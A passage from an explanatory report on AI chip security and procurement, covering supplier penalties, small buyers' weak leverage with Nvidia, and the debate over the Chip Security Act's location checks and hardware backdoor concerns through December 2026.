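and the company comes out ahead by cheating. If more frequent audits raise the chance to 20%, the expected penalty becomes $400,000 and screening is cheaper. The developer could instead double the penalty, but suppliers usually insist on a cap, often tied to the value of the contract.

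The same cap means that damages won't cover the loss of a stolen model. If the model cost $200 million to train and the repairer's liability stops at $2 million, the developer can recover at most 1% of its cost, and only if it can prove who was responsible. Penalties also do little to deter a spy agency, which may be willing to let the supplier pay them.

### Why a small buyer gets the standard terms

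All of these clauses need a supplier's consent. Suppose a young AI company wants to buy 500 accelerators from Nvidia, at an assumed $35,000 each, and asks it to let the company's auditor into the packaging plant. The order is worth $17.5 million, less than 1% of what Nvidia earned from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from those sales and tells investors to expect nothing from the Chinese market.

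While accelerators are scarce, Nvidia can respond to a buyer who wants an audit with an order of 500 chips by selling them to someone who doesn't. The buyer can't switch suppliers as easily, because using another maker's chips would mean rewriting software and perhaps joining another queue. An audit also costs Nvidia about as much for 500 chips as for 500,000, and Nvidia may need TSMC or a packaging company to agree to it. The Foundation for American Innovation also attributes buyers' weak position in procurement to the small number of AI hardware vendors.

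A small buyer does better to ask for things that already exist, such as attestation, published reference hashes and a firm date for security patches. It can also rent from a large cloud provider that has negotiated better terms, though it then has to trust that provider. It should bargain hardest with repair and disposal firms, which have more competitors and would notice losing a customer. Its bargaining power with labelling firms is somewhere in between, since ordinary annotators are easier to replace than doctors and lawyers.

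Sometimes the supplier sets security terms for the buyer. Around the start of December 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the US (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for government audits.

### Should chips have to report where they are?

Nvidia made that announcement as Congress was preparing to require something similar. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from getting advanced AI chips into China. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The bill doesn't necessarily require a new circuit, because the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something as simple as periodic inspections,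 according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

The most demanding option is a location check. One way to do it is for a server in a known place to request remote attestation and time the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives after $t$ milliseconds puts the chip within

$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometres}$$

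If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has extracted its identity key and put the key in a computer near the server.

Supporters say that export controls fail if nobody knows where the chips end up. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the country to be "tagged", Eastland reports. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking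 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions. The Fleet Intelligence announcement makes the association's claim harder to believe, at least for tracking by software.

Nvidia's security objection is more serious. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in backdoor or kill switch would help hackers and hostile states, because every chip would share the same weakness. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws.

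That argument is strong against a remote off switch. Someone who stole its key could stop training runs all over the world, so the key, like the firmware signing keys, would be among the things most worth stealing. The argument is weaker against a location check, which only reports where an accelerator is and works much like the attestation that Nvidia already sells. But a location check adds code to a part of the system that has to be trustworthy, and whoever collects the reports learns where the accelerators are. It also needs an outside connection, which the SL5 draft forbids for the most sensitive clusters. If a developer built such a cluster abroad, inspections would suit it better.

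Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out a weakness in the inspections. They are "periodic" in the committee's text, so a smuggler who knows the date could move chips in or out before the inspector arrives, a problem that random visits would fix.

On 31 July 2025, days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence. The regulator may have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But it was also in the position of any buyer that distrusts a chip's designer and can't compare the circuits with the layout. A legal duty to add tracking would make Nvidia's denials less convincing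 to foreign customers, even if the feature did only what the law required.

Opponents in the US fear that those customers will go elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put communications satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those figures are weak evidence about the effect of location checks, because Chinese buyers already face limits on the best American chips. The satellite comparison applies better to buyers in countries that could choose either American or Chinese chips.

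By November the Senate had added the Chip Security Act to its version of the next defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to keep all three in the final package. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything in that package because Trump wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). At that point Congress had not yet passed the bill, and the White House could still press for changes.
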